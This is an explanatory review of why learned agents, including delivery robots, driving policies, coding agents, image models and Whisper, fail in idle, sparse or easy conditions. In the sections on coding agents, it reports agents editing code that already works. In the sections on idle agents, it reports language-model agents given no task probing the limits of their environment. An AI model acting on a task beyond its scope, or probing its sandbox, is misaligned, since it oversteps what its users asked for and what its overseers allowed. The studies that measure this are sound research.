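# Why learned agents misbehave in quiet, low-activity conditions

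## What quiet conditions are and how training treats them

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a self-driving car or a program that repairs software on request. Engineers mostly train agents on eventful situations, such as crowded junctions or software with bugs. Many agents then spend much of their time in use in quiet conditions, which are situations that are idle, sparse or easy. Some agents behave oddly in these conditions. For example, a car may stop on an empty road, or a repair program may rewrite code that already works.

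A delivery robot is a wheeled box with a camera that carries meals along the pavement. Its makers might train it on busy daytime pavements and then send it out at five in the morning, when hardly anyone is about. It may cope badly, even though the job looks easier, because it may have learned very little about empty pavements.

### Agents, policies and training distributions

The robot's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes a policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. For instance, when a pedestrian is two metres ahead, the policy might assign a probability of 0.9 to slowing down and 0.1 to swerving. Imitation learning adjusts these probabilities until the robot's actions resemble those of human operators in recordings. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives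 a numerical reward for the results, and training makes the actions that lead to higher rewards more likely.

Robots much like this one exist. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by imitation on about 50 hours of recordings from Coco Robotics, a delivery-robot company. The policy takes the last sixteen camera frames, the robot's recent movements and a goal point, and produces candidate paths for the next eight seconds.

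*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot as acting in a loop, in which it senses, decides and moves, and its movement influences what it senses next. On an empty pavement, the next camera image depends almost entirely on what the robot has just done, whereas on a busy one it also depends on other people. A robot that halts for no reason on an empty pavement will therefore see the same picture a moment later. Small errors can also carry a robot into situations that were never in the recordings it learned from. For that reason, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), closely imitating the recorded actions does not guarantee success in use.

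An agent's training distribution is the range of situations it trained on, together with how often each occurred. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike what that distribution would produce. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the textbook case of a self-driving car that learns in certain cities and then has to drive in others. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that researchers have no generally agreed definition of the term. One of their own examples is a delivery drone that learns from daytime images and flies at night. The drone gets different inputs at night, but the right answer for any given input is still the same. This is also true of the robot at five in the morning, which now meets far more empty pavement but should drive on it as it would at any other hour.

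Sinha and colleagues add that a model may predict badly on rare inputs even when training and use follow the same distribution, because the finite training set held too few of them. A handful of dawn recordings would therefore include the empty pavement in the training distribution without teaching the robot to handle it well.

People tend to picture the unfamiliar as the difficult, and test accordingly. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), robot policies trained among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in an arena three metres square. The tests ran from 11 pedestrians up to 21. No test had five pedestrians, or none, although an empty arena is further from the training range than a crowd of 17. (In some kinds of data the simplest input of all lies outside the typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall.)

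### Idle, sparse and easy

A condition is idle when nothing calls for action, either because there is no task or the task requires waiting. The delivery robot is idle when it stands outside a closed restaurant with no order to carry. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) studied the software equivalent by placing language-model agents in a nearly empty set of folders with instructions such as "You have no assigned task."

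A sparse input, such as silence, a blank image or a flat signal, carries little information. A robot gets one when its camera faces a plain wall at close range. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the limitations of its pavement robot, which has a single camera and can do worse around textureless surfaces, where it struggles to make out three-dimensional structure. The paper doesn't report how much worse it does.

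An easy case is a task that is simpler than those the agent trained on or nearly finished, such as a clear, straight run of twenty metres to the customer's door. The best-measured example comes from software. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The correct response was to leave the code unchanged. Across five models, the agents changed working code in 35 to 65% of cases.

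Easy cases, sparse inputs and idle conditions are worth distinguishing because an agent may handle one well and another badly. An empty street at dawn is an easy case for a robot delivering a parcel. The image still contains kerbs, doorways and parked bicycles, so the input is sparse only if the street is so dark that the camera records almost nothing. The condition becomes idle only once the robot has nowhere to go.

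### Opposite reasons for the same failure

Imitation learning lowers the policy's average error over all recorded moments. If q is the share of those moments that are quiet, then

average error = q × (error in quiet moments) + (1 − q) × (error in busy moments).

Suppose quiet is rare, with q at 0.01. A mistake the policy makes in every quiet moment adds about as much to the average as the same mistake made in one busy moment in a hundred. Correcting it would barely improve the average, so training may leave it in place, and the robot may reach the empty street with a policy that fits only crowds.

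Now suppose that quiet is very common, with q at 0.9. A policy that ignores the camera and carries on will be right most of the time, so this shortcut scores well. Driving research ran into this problem. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for driving software, came about partly because roughly 75% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, involve trivial straight driving. "Blind" policies, which received only the car's own past motion, matched the best published results on nuScenes. Such a policy looks competent while conditions stay quiet but fails when they change, for example when a stationary robot should start moving or the only pedestrian of the morning steps out.

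Training can also include quiet conditions without teaching the agent how to act in them, because every action turns out equally well. Suppose the robot's makers use reinforcement learning, with points for arriving and penalties for collisions. On an empty pavement, the robot arrives unharmed and gets the same score whether it keeps left, keeps right or weaves gently between the two. Training therefore gives it no reason to prefer any of these, and its behaviour there carries over from busier places.

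Coding agents come close to this last situation. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning behind current models draws mostly on tasks that require a change, in which case leaving code alone never earns a reward. They did not test this by training a model on a different mix of tasks, but their experiments with instructions fit the idea. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, to reproduce the bug before fixing it, it recognised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was gone but left the code untouched in only 65.5%. When the instruction added that the agent should make no changes if the bug was absent, recognition barely changed, at 81.0%, while the share of runs with untouched code rose to 80.5%. The agent had mainly lacked the idea that doing nothing could count as success. However, when the code contained a faulty or partial fix, agents with the amended instruction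 more often left it broken.

These causes call for different repairs. More recordings of empty pavements would help a robot trained on too few, but they would strengthen the shortcut in a robot trained on too many and do nothing for one whose rewards do not distinguish between actions. A robot that fails on an empty street at five in the morning may have been trained on too many such streets, although the natural guess is that it was trained on none.

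### From recordings to training data

How common quiet conditions are in training depends heavily on how engineers process their recordings beforehand. The raw recordings are mostly uneventful. *NAVSIM* used 120 hours of driving to score a dummy driver that always holds its speed and heading. On a scale that combines safety, progress and comfort, the dummy scored 79%, against 91% for human drivers. *NAVSIM* then removed the scenes in which the dummy did well or the recorded human scored badly. On the remaining scenes, the dummy scored 22% and the humans 95%.

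Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filtered far more severely to build a public dataset of unusual situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the method on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. An automated search for events such as vehicles cutting in and debris on the road kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then cut this to 0.03% of the original mileage. The finished dataset contains about twelve hours of driving. Outside researchers who train on it get almost no ordinary driving, though this doesn't imply that Waymo's own cars learn only from such material.

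Selection of this sort is normal practice. *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) reports that driving datasets are typically filtered with simple rules that look for interactions, such as one car crossing another's path. *Argoverse 2* (2023) scored each log for "interestingness". Other projects adjust the proportions of their data instead of discarding nearly all of it. *DriveWAM* (2026) gives accident scenes a weight of 5.0, animals on the road 3.5, and frequent or minor features between 0.5 and 1.5. It keeps half of the remaining low-scoring clips so that ordinary driving is still represented.

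Developers have good reasons to reduce the share of quiet data in training. The *CarLLaVA* team (2024) first trained its driving model on all its data and found that the model learned straight, hazard-free driving early, so further training on it wasted computing time. The team then sampled by type of event, drawing one category from the whole dataset to keep a little uneventful driving. He and colleagues thinned out the straight stretches that dominated the Coco Robotics recordings and dropped segments with abnormal motion, including some in which a stationary robot appeared to rotate.

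Where no recordings exist, engineers build tasks, and they build them around events. The tasks that Gloaguen and colleagues adapted come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. Each original task began as an accepted change to a real program that made at least one failing test pass. A report that needed no change could never have entered the collection. (Trainers of language models likewise often drop questions that a model already answers reliably.)

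Filtering the tests as well as the training data can hide poor performance in quiet conditions. *NAVSIM* uses the same filter for both, so a policy that had become worse on empty roads would lose hardly any points. In He and colleagues' street trials, a pedestrian crossed the robot's path twice on every route. *DriveWAM* is a partial exception because its 1,000 test clips include 200 ordinary ones as a control.

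### What would count as evidence

To show that quiet itself causes trouble, an experimenter has to find that the same agent behaves worse when only the level of activity drops. For the delivery robot, that means running it many times on the same pavement in the same light, with twenty pedestrians and then with none. Testing it at five in the morning would not isolate the effect of quiet, because the street is also darker and perhaps wet, and the shutters are down, so a failure could be due to one of those differences instead.

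Lower activity often does no harm. In *SNAP* (2026), a robot policy reached its goal in 82.0% of simulated runs with 10 pedestrians and in 73.2% with 16. Ten pedestrians is not an empty street, but the policy did better with fewer people. Similarly, in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), language models trained on the hardest of five levels of problems could still solve the simple ones.

Kozachek and Srivastava come closest to a proper matched comparison. They ran ten language models with the same instructions and surrounding software in the nearly empty folders and in folders full of public-service records, such as budgets and staffing tables. In both settings, nothing happened unless the agent acted. The agents spent 0.87 turns per run on boundary probing (testing or reasoning about the limits of their environment) in the nearly empty folders, compared with 0.34 when records were present.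 The share of runs that produced any work barely differed, at 16.0% in the nearly empty folders and 18.7% with records.

The gap in probing is large and remains when individual models are excluded, but its size depends on the exact wording of the instructions. The empty runs had a limit of 100 turns and the others 50, so Kozachek and Srivastava cut both to 50 before counting. Part of the gap may arise because agents with records spent about four more turns per run re-reading files, which left fewer turns for anything else. The probing was also mostly harmless, and in the runs with records it consisted largely of reasoning about blocked software imports.

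The already-fixed bugs are a less exact match. The same programs appear with and without the fix, but the correct response changes from editing the code to leaving it alone, so the two versions need different scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 72.0% of the bugs when they were present and correctly left the code alone in 65.0% of cases when the bugs were already fixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.8% and 60.5%. Both agents fail surprisingly often at leaving fixed code alone, which should be trivial, but these figures don't show that they do worse at it than at real repairs.

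Many reported cases provide much weaker evidence than either experiment. They come from live use, where, as Kozachek and Srivastava note, files appear, colleagues reply and deadlines move, so nobody can tell from the record whether an agent acted on its own or responded to its surroundings. A report of a car stopping on an empty road doesn't include a matching run on a busy one. Counting faults can also mislead. If a delivery robot spends nine tenths of its hours on empty pavements, about nine tenths of its randomly timed faults will happen there, even if the emptiness doesn't cause them.

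## Why the simplest input can be the least familiar

Most minutes on a pavement are uneventful, but a delivery robot's recordings may still include no long stretch in which nothing happens at all. Its makers might therefore overestimate how thoroughly the recordings cover quiet conditions. A completely quiet day, or a completely blank image, can be so rare that no training set will ever contain one.

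### A thousand quiet minutes

Suppose that each minute is uneventful with probability 0.9, whatever happened in the minutes before it, and that a recording lasts 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The single most probable recording is the one without any events. Its probability is

0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶,

so no fleet of robots would ever produce it.

Any particular recording with 100 events, each in a specified minute, is far less probable than the eventless recording, at 0.9⁹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴². But there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to place 100 events in 1,000 minutes, and together these recordings have a probability of about 4%. Recordings with between 69 and 131 events account for about 99.9%. The eventless recording hardly ever occurs because there is only one way for a recording to have no events.

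Information theory gives the typical set, where nearly all samples fall, an exact definition. The surprise of a recording x is −log₂ p(x) bits, and its average over all recordings, the entropy H, comes to 0.469 bits per minute here. A recording of N minutes is typical if its own surprise per minute is within a small margin ε of that average:

|−(1/N) log₂ p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

With a margin of 0.1 bits, the typical recordings are exactly those with 69 to 131 events. The recording with no events is too predictable to be in this set, with a surprise of only 0.152 bits per minute.

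Real quiet comes in stretches, so long unbroken quiet is much less rare. If nine minutes in ten are still quiet overall, but a quiet minute is followed by another 99% of the time, the probability of 1,000 quiet minutes in a row rises to about 1 in 25,000. A large fleet might record that a few times. The extreme figure depends on the minutes being independent, so the argument is strongest for data with many parts that vary more or less separately.

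### The centre of a Gaussian

Images have many such parts. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that each number comes independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that 0 stands for mid-grey. The log density of a picture x is then

log p(x) = constant − ½‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the centre. The density is highest at the centre itself, which is a flat grey picture.

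Samples almost never land near the centre. Each of the 3,072 squared numbers in x averages 1, so ‖x‖² averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. A sample's distance from the centre is therefore about √3072 ≈ 55.4, and it varies by only about 0.7. Log density is ½ × 3,072 = 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher at the centre than at a typical sample, but density is probability per unit of volume, and there is very little volume near the centre. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r³⁰⁷¹, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 55.4.

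For a single picture, the typical set is defined by ½ |‖x‖² − 3,072| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on an all-grey image, whose samples never look grey.

### Image models that prefer house numbers

Some image models learn to estimate a picture's likelihood, which is its probability or probability density under their training distribution. A system could use this estimate as a safeguard by declining to act on any input with a low likelihood.

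The same group had already found a serious problem with that safeguard. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model that converts images into Gaussian noise through reversible steps, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The model then assigned higher likelihood to photographed house numbers from the SVHN collection, which were unlike anything in its training data, than to unseen CIFAR-10 pictures. The house numbers took 2.39 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 pictures 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits per picture.

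Pictures of one constant colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension. The effect also appeared in PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it. The reverse did not happen, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Silence poses a comparable problem for speech models, and some anomaly detectors miss simple anomalies.

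Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result through variance. If a foreign collection q has the same average image as the training collection p*, the difference in their average log-likelihoods is roughly

½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)],

where x₀ is the shared average image, ∇² log p is the curvature of the model's log density there, each Σ is a covariance matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Near a Gaussian-like peak the curvature is negative, so a collection with less variance gets a higher likelihood. House numbers have nearly the same average as CIFAR-10, and their variance is 11 to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. They "sit inside" CIFAR-10, much as the grey picture sits inside the Gaussian shell. As a check, the team moved the pixels of both collections towards mid-grey, and the likelihoods rose. The formula is a crude local approximation, though, and the team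 worked it out only for a simplified version of Glow.

### Complexity and compressed size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that input complexity was responsible. They scored twelve image collections with models trained on CIFAR-10. Flat colours got the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters on empty backgrounds, and random noise got the lowest.

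Their pooling experiment reduced image complexity in steps. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels in square blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, and enlarged the results to the original size. A block size of 32 turns the whole picture into a single colour. Likelihood rose with each increase in block size.

Averaging also pulls the pixels towards mid-grey, so either lower complexity or the lower variance discussed earlier could explain the result. The flat-colour collection separates the two explanations better, because its random colours give its pixels more variance than CIFAR-10's, and it still had the highest likelihood.

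Serrà and colleagues measured each picture's complexity by compressing it losslessly with PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF and recording the compressed size in bits per dimension. The correlation between this size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The pictures ranged from noise to flat colour, and such a wide range helps produce strong correlations. Even so, compressed size alone ranked pictures of house numbers against CIFAR-10 pictures almost exactly as likelihood did.

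Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the model's own cost in bits:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits per dimension. A higher S means a more foreign picture. To take invented figures, suppose a picture of a horse costs the model 2.2 bits and the compressor 5.0, so that S is −2.8. A house number costs 1.2 and 3.0, which gives −1.8. The house number is cheaper for the model, but the model saves less on it relative to a general-purpose compressor, so it counts as more foreign. In statistical terms, S compares the trained model with a model of images in general.

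The table gives results for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor. Each figure is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign picture scores as more foreign than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 picture. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means the ranking is backwards.

| Foreign pictures | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
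|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

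The correction helps most where simple foreign pictures had received higher likelihoods than familiar ones. It helps little with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which are about as complex as CIFAR-10 and share some of its subjects, and with PixelCNN++ it makes detection of TinyImageNet slightly worse. The results also depend on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, S reached 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and only 0.493 with JPEG2000.

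### Testing for typicality

The typical set suggests a different repair, which is to treat an unusually high likelihood as suspicious too. The test that Nalisnick and colleagues published in 2019 works as follows:

1. Train the model, keeping some of the data aside for validation.
2. Estimate the model's entropy by averaging −log p(x) over the training data.
3. Draw many batches of M examples from the validation data. For each batch, average −log p(x) and record how far the result is from the entropy.
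4. Set the threshold so that 99% of these validation batches fall below it.
5. Compute the same distance for a new batch, and reject the batch if the distance exceeds the threshold.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of house-number batches when each batch had two images, and all of them when each had ten. It wrongly rejected about 1% of batches of CIFAR-10 images.

The test needs a batch of inputs, but an agent usually has to act on one at a time. A robot could pool consecutive camera frames, but the test assumes independent examples, and frames from an empty street are nearly identical. Serrà and colleagues tried a version for single pictures, based on how far each picture's log-likelihood was from the average. With Glow, its AUROC was 0.845 for house numbers but 0.458 for celebrity faces, slightly worse than guessing.

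Larger batches don't always help. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 pictures in each. PixelCNN trained on clothing rejected about 1% of NotMNIST batches of 25. Here the foreign and familiar pictures had almost the same spread of likelihoods, so a test that uses only the likelihood can't tell them apart. The team also tested the Gaussian shell idea more literally, by measuring whether Glow's internal code for a picture lay about √3072 from the centre. This test caught only 19% of house-number batches of ten, while the main test caught 100%, so the shell is at best a rough description of what happens inside Glow.

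A later variant uses the slope of the log-likelihood instead of its value. In the Gaussian example, the size of the slope is about 55.4 at a usual sample and zero at the centre, so it distinguishes the flat grey picture from usual samples. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports that this score does well on several benchmarks, despite criticism of the idea behind it.

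### The dispute over the explanation

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) make much of that criticism in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, where they blame errors in the models. CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, and they think it never would, however many pictures its makers collected. The true probability of a house number under the distribution CIFAR-10 was drawn from is therefore zero, and a model that gives it a high likelihood is wrong.

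The error could be very small. Suppose there are a million genuine pictures, all equally probable, and 100 foreign ones. A model that moves just over 0.01% of its total probability onto the foreign pictures will give each of them a higher probability than any genuine one. It would still generate a foreign picture only about once in 10,000 attempts, and its average log-likelihood on genuine pictures would fall only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, so ordinary checks would miss the error. The example requires that there be few foreign pictures. Simple pictures meet this condition, because there are only as many flat-colour images as there are colours, but vastly more textured ones. So Zhang and colleagues also have a reason to expect the problem with simple inputs.

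They also object to the typical set itself. If we take the set of typical 1,000-minute recordings and replace one that has 100 events with the eventless one, the new set is the same size and slightly more probable. If we trust the typical set because it is small and holds nearly all the probability, we have at least as much reason to trust the new set, and by that set the eventless recording is normal.

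Other experiments support the view that model error is a cause. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which a badly matched model gives 0 the highest likelihood, although 0 is highly atypical of the data. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019), Kamoi and Kobayashi trained Glow on pictures of trousers and trainers. When they replaced the single Gaussian inside the model with one for each kind of clothing, the log-likelihood of handwritten digits fell from −1,372 to −2,680. The two clusters in the data were not the whole cause, however, because the digits' likelihood was still too high when the model had one Gaussian and was trained on only one kind of clothing. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* identifies a different weakness in flow models,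 which learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training pictures.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a typicality-based test works well on the standard comparisons, and concludes that the failure of likelihood alone to detect outliers is not clear proof of a faulty model. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may succeed because they compensate for a fault in the model. If a model wrongly assigns very high likelihoods to images unlike its training data, a test that flags unusual likelihoods will catch them, whether or not the typical set is the right definition of normal.

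Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model without any error would not settle the matter, because density depends on how the data are represented. If a reversible function f re-expresses x, then

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|,

so density falls wherever f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. The Gaussian shows how much this matters. In ordinary coordinates its density peaks at the centre. In coordinates that give each point's distance and direction, the density is highest near distance 55.4 and falls to zero at the centre, although the samples are the same. Le Lan and Dinh show that some function can give every point the same density, and then the typicality test accepts everything. A ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because the correction factor cancels. The score S has the form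 of such a ratio, but someone still has to choose what to compare the model with, and the poor results with JPEG2000 show that the choice matters.

The quiet minutes are discrete, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but the choice of what to log has a similar effect. If the robot's log lists every minute, the eventless recording is the most probable entry. If it lists only the number of events in each recording, 100 is the most probable entry and zero is extremely improbable.

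Le Lan and Dinh also doubt that images of house numbers have zero probability under CIFAR-10. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to the training images gives every possible image some density, and Nalisnick and colleagues did add noise during training. We can't test whether the two collections overlap, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their own assumption can't be tested either.

Despite these objections, extreme quiet is still rare. Re-expressing the data changes densities, but not how often a recording without events occurs. Many image models still assign higher likelihoods to simple unfamiliar pictures than to their own training data, whichever explanation is right. A robot that stopped only for low-likelihood images could therefore keep driving with a lens cap over its camera. The objections do weaken the case for using the typical set as a general boundary between familiar and unfamiliar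 inputs. These studies scored pictures and did not run agents, so they don't show whether a policy would behave oddly when given a blank image.

### Diffusion and rectified-flow models

Diffusion models are newer and work differently, but they have the same bias. They learn to predict the noise added to a picture, and they generate images by removing noise step by step. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, traced the bias to the steps with little noise. Faint noise is easier to detect on a smooth picture than on a textured one, so a simple picture gives a smaller prediction error and therefore a higher likelihood. Their model trained on CIFAR-10 made smaller errors on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 at every noise level. When they trained a model on clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, its errors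 were smaller on the digits than on clothing only when there was little noise.

This let Goodier and Campbell correct for complexity without an outside compressor. They took the error at low noise levels, which mostly reflects complexity, and subtracted the error over all levels. The AUROC was between 0.985 and 1.000 for clothing against digits, and between 0.947 and 0.964 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, depending on where they set the limit for low noise. They tried only these two pairs, and in both the foreign pictures are simpler than the training data, so the results don't show how the correction handles foreign pictures of equal complexity.

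Rectified-flow models, which learn nearly straight paths from noise to images, underlie recent image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) examined CIFAR-10 images held out of training. The images with the highest likelihoods were plain and compressed well, while those with the lowest were complex. This shows a bias toward simple images within one dataset, but not whether it extends to images from other datasets.

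Rao and Moyer mainly wanted to tell whether a given picture had been in the training set. Their test averages the model's predictions for a picture and measures how far the result is from the picture itself, with a small distance suggesting that the model has memorised it. Simple pictures had small distances whether or not they had been in training, so one that hadn't could easily pass for a memorised picture. Dividing the distance by the picture's JPEG size raised the test's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.75 to 0.85. With false alarms held at 1%, it raised the share of training pictures that the test correctly identified from about 3% to 28%.

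## What a model outputs when the input says almost nothing

A delivery robot with a lens cap over its camera still outputs a speed and a direction. The image shows nothing of the robot's surroundings, so both must come from what the network already contains.

### A two-layer network at zero input

Suppose that a very small network sets the robot's speed from two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which measure how much detail there is in the left and right halves of the camera image. It has two hidden units:

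h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

speed = 1.5 − 0.2 h₁ + c h₂, in metres per second.

The 1 and the 1.5 are bias terms, which the network adds regardless of the input. The weight c starts at a random value before training.

In the training images, x₁ and x₂ are always at least 1. For example, an image with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 0 and a speed of 0.9. Because h₂ is 0 for every training image, c never affects the output and gets no training signal.

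With the lens cap on, x₁ and x₂ are both 0, so their weights have no effect. h₁ becomes 0, h₂ becomes 1, and the speed is 1.5 + c. The robot stands still if c started at −1.5, but if c started at 0.5 it drives at 2 metres per second, though it never went above 1.1 in training. The two versions behave identically on every training image, so no test on similar images could distinguish them.

Any two-layer network of this kind, with weights W and biases b, outputs W₂ max(0, b₁) + b₂ when its input is zero. Many developers add weight decay, which pulls unused weights towards zero, so c would shrink and the speed would approach 1.5. They also usually subtract the average colour of the training images, which makes the zero input a flat picture in that colour rather than a black one.

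### Drift towards a constant answer

Larger networks are often more predictable than this. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, outputs tended to converge on a single answer. It was usually close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input at all. For training labels y₁ to y_N and a loss L, that answer is the constant f that minimises

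(1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ).

When the loss is squared error, the constant output is the average label, so a robot that learned its speeds this way would tend towards the average speed in its training data. For an ordinary classifier, the constant output is a set of probabilities that match how often each class appears in the training data.

The team trained networks on seven image datasets and one dataset of Amazon reviews, using three different losses. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred and noisy photographs, sketches of objects the network had learned from photographs, and skin images from patients in another country. The team also used a small separate classifier to distinguish each test set from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the constant.

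Kang and colleagues traced the drift to shrinking features. Each layer multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights, and training aligns that matrix with the few directions in which familiar features lie. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication makes them smaller. This shrinkage builds up from layer to layer, so the biases dominate near the output. The team calculated what a network would output if the features at a late layer were exactly zero, and the result was close to the best constant. Late biases affect the output for every training input, so training constrains them much more than it constrained c in the small example.

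One exception was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant, but speckling them with noise moved the estimates away from it, towards higher ages. The team suspects that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blur is closer than noise to a quiet input because it removes detail, but none of the datasets consisted of blank images. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the outputs of simple networks become linear along any direction away from zero, so they can keep growing instead of settling. In the small example, the speed falls steadily as detail increases and turns negative once x₁ + x₂ exceeds 7.5. However, the proof is about inputs that get larger, while quiet conditions usually make them smaller.

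### When the constant is a safe action

Kang and colleagues also let networks abstain. A correct classification earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. One kind of network learned to predict the reward for each choice. With ten equally common classes, guessing any one class without looking scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so a network that reverts to predicting average rewards will abstain. On four datasets, these networks did abstain more often as the inputs became stranger. Ordinary classifiers almost never did, because no training label had ever been "abstain". The two kinds scored about the same on familiar inputs.

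Falling back on averages is cautious only if acting blindly went badly on average in training. Suppose that a simulated delivery robot tries actions at random, earning 1 point for each metre it drives safely, losing 20 for a collision and getting 0 for standing still. On crowded pavements, where it hits something in one metre out of ten, driving earns 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average. A robot that reverts to this average will stop when its camera goes dark. On nearly empty pavements, with one collision in a hundred metres, driving earns 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, and the robot will carry on with the lens cap in place. (Stopping isn't always safe either, for instance halfway across a road.)

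### The learned prior

Models that generate text don't settle on one constant, because every word they produce changes the context for the next. Suppose that a speech recogniser has received the audio a and has written the words w₁ to wₜ₋₁. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next word satisfies

p(wₜ | w₁…wₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(wₜ | w₁…wₜ₋₁) × p(a | w₁…wₜ).

The first factor on the right is how often the word follows the earlier ones in the training transcripts. The second is how well the audio fits the words. If the audio fits every candidate equally well, the second factor makes no difference and the first decides. What the model then tends to output is its learned prior. (Language-model agents that are given no task are in a similar position, as little in their context indicates what should come next.)

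In an invented example, the prior at the start of a transcript gives "thank" a probability of 0.04, "so" 0.03 and the end-of-transcript marker 0.01. A recogniser that always picks the most probable option writes "thank". That word is now part of the context, so "you" may follow with a probability of 0.9, and "for watching" may come next if many of the training transcripts came from online videos.

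Silence is good evidence that nobody spoke, so the correct transcript is empty. But a speech recogniser can learn this only from recordings with empty transcripts. Zolkepli (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that speech collections contain almost none, because their makers cut the recordings down to the parts with speech. Zolkepli searched two collections of online audio for clips that made a recogniser loop or write words where nobody spoke. This happened with 54.70% of clips in AudioSet, which is not cut down to speech, and 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which is.

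### Whisper on pauses and noise

The recogniser in that search was OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, which is the best-studied case. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 13,140 short segments of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed everything twice in the spring of 2023 and looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the person had said. Manual checks confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. In one, a speaker retelling Cinderella trailed off after "danced with the prince and", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

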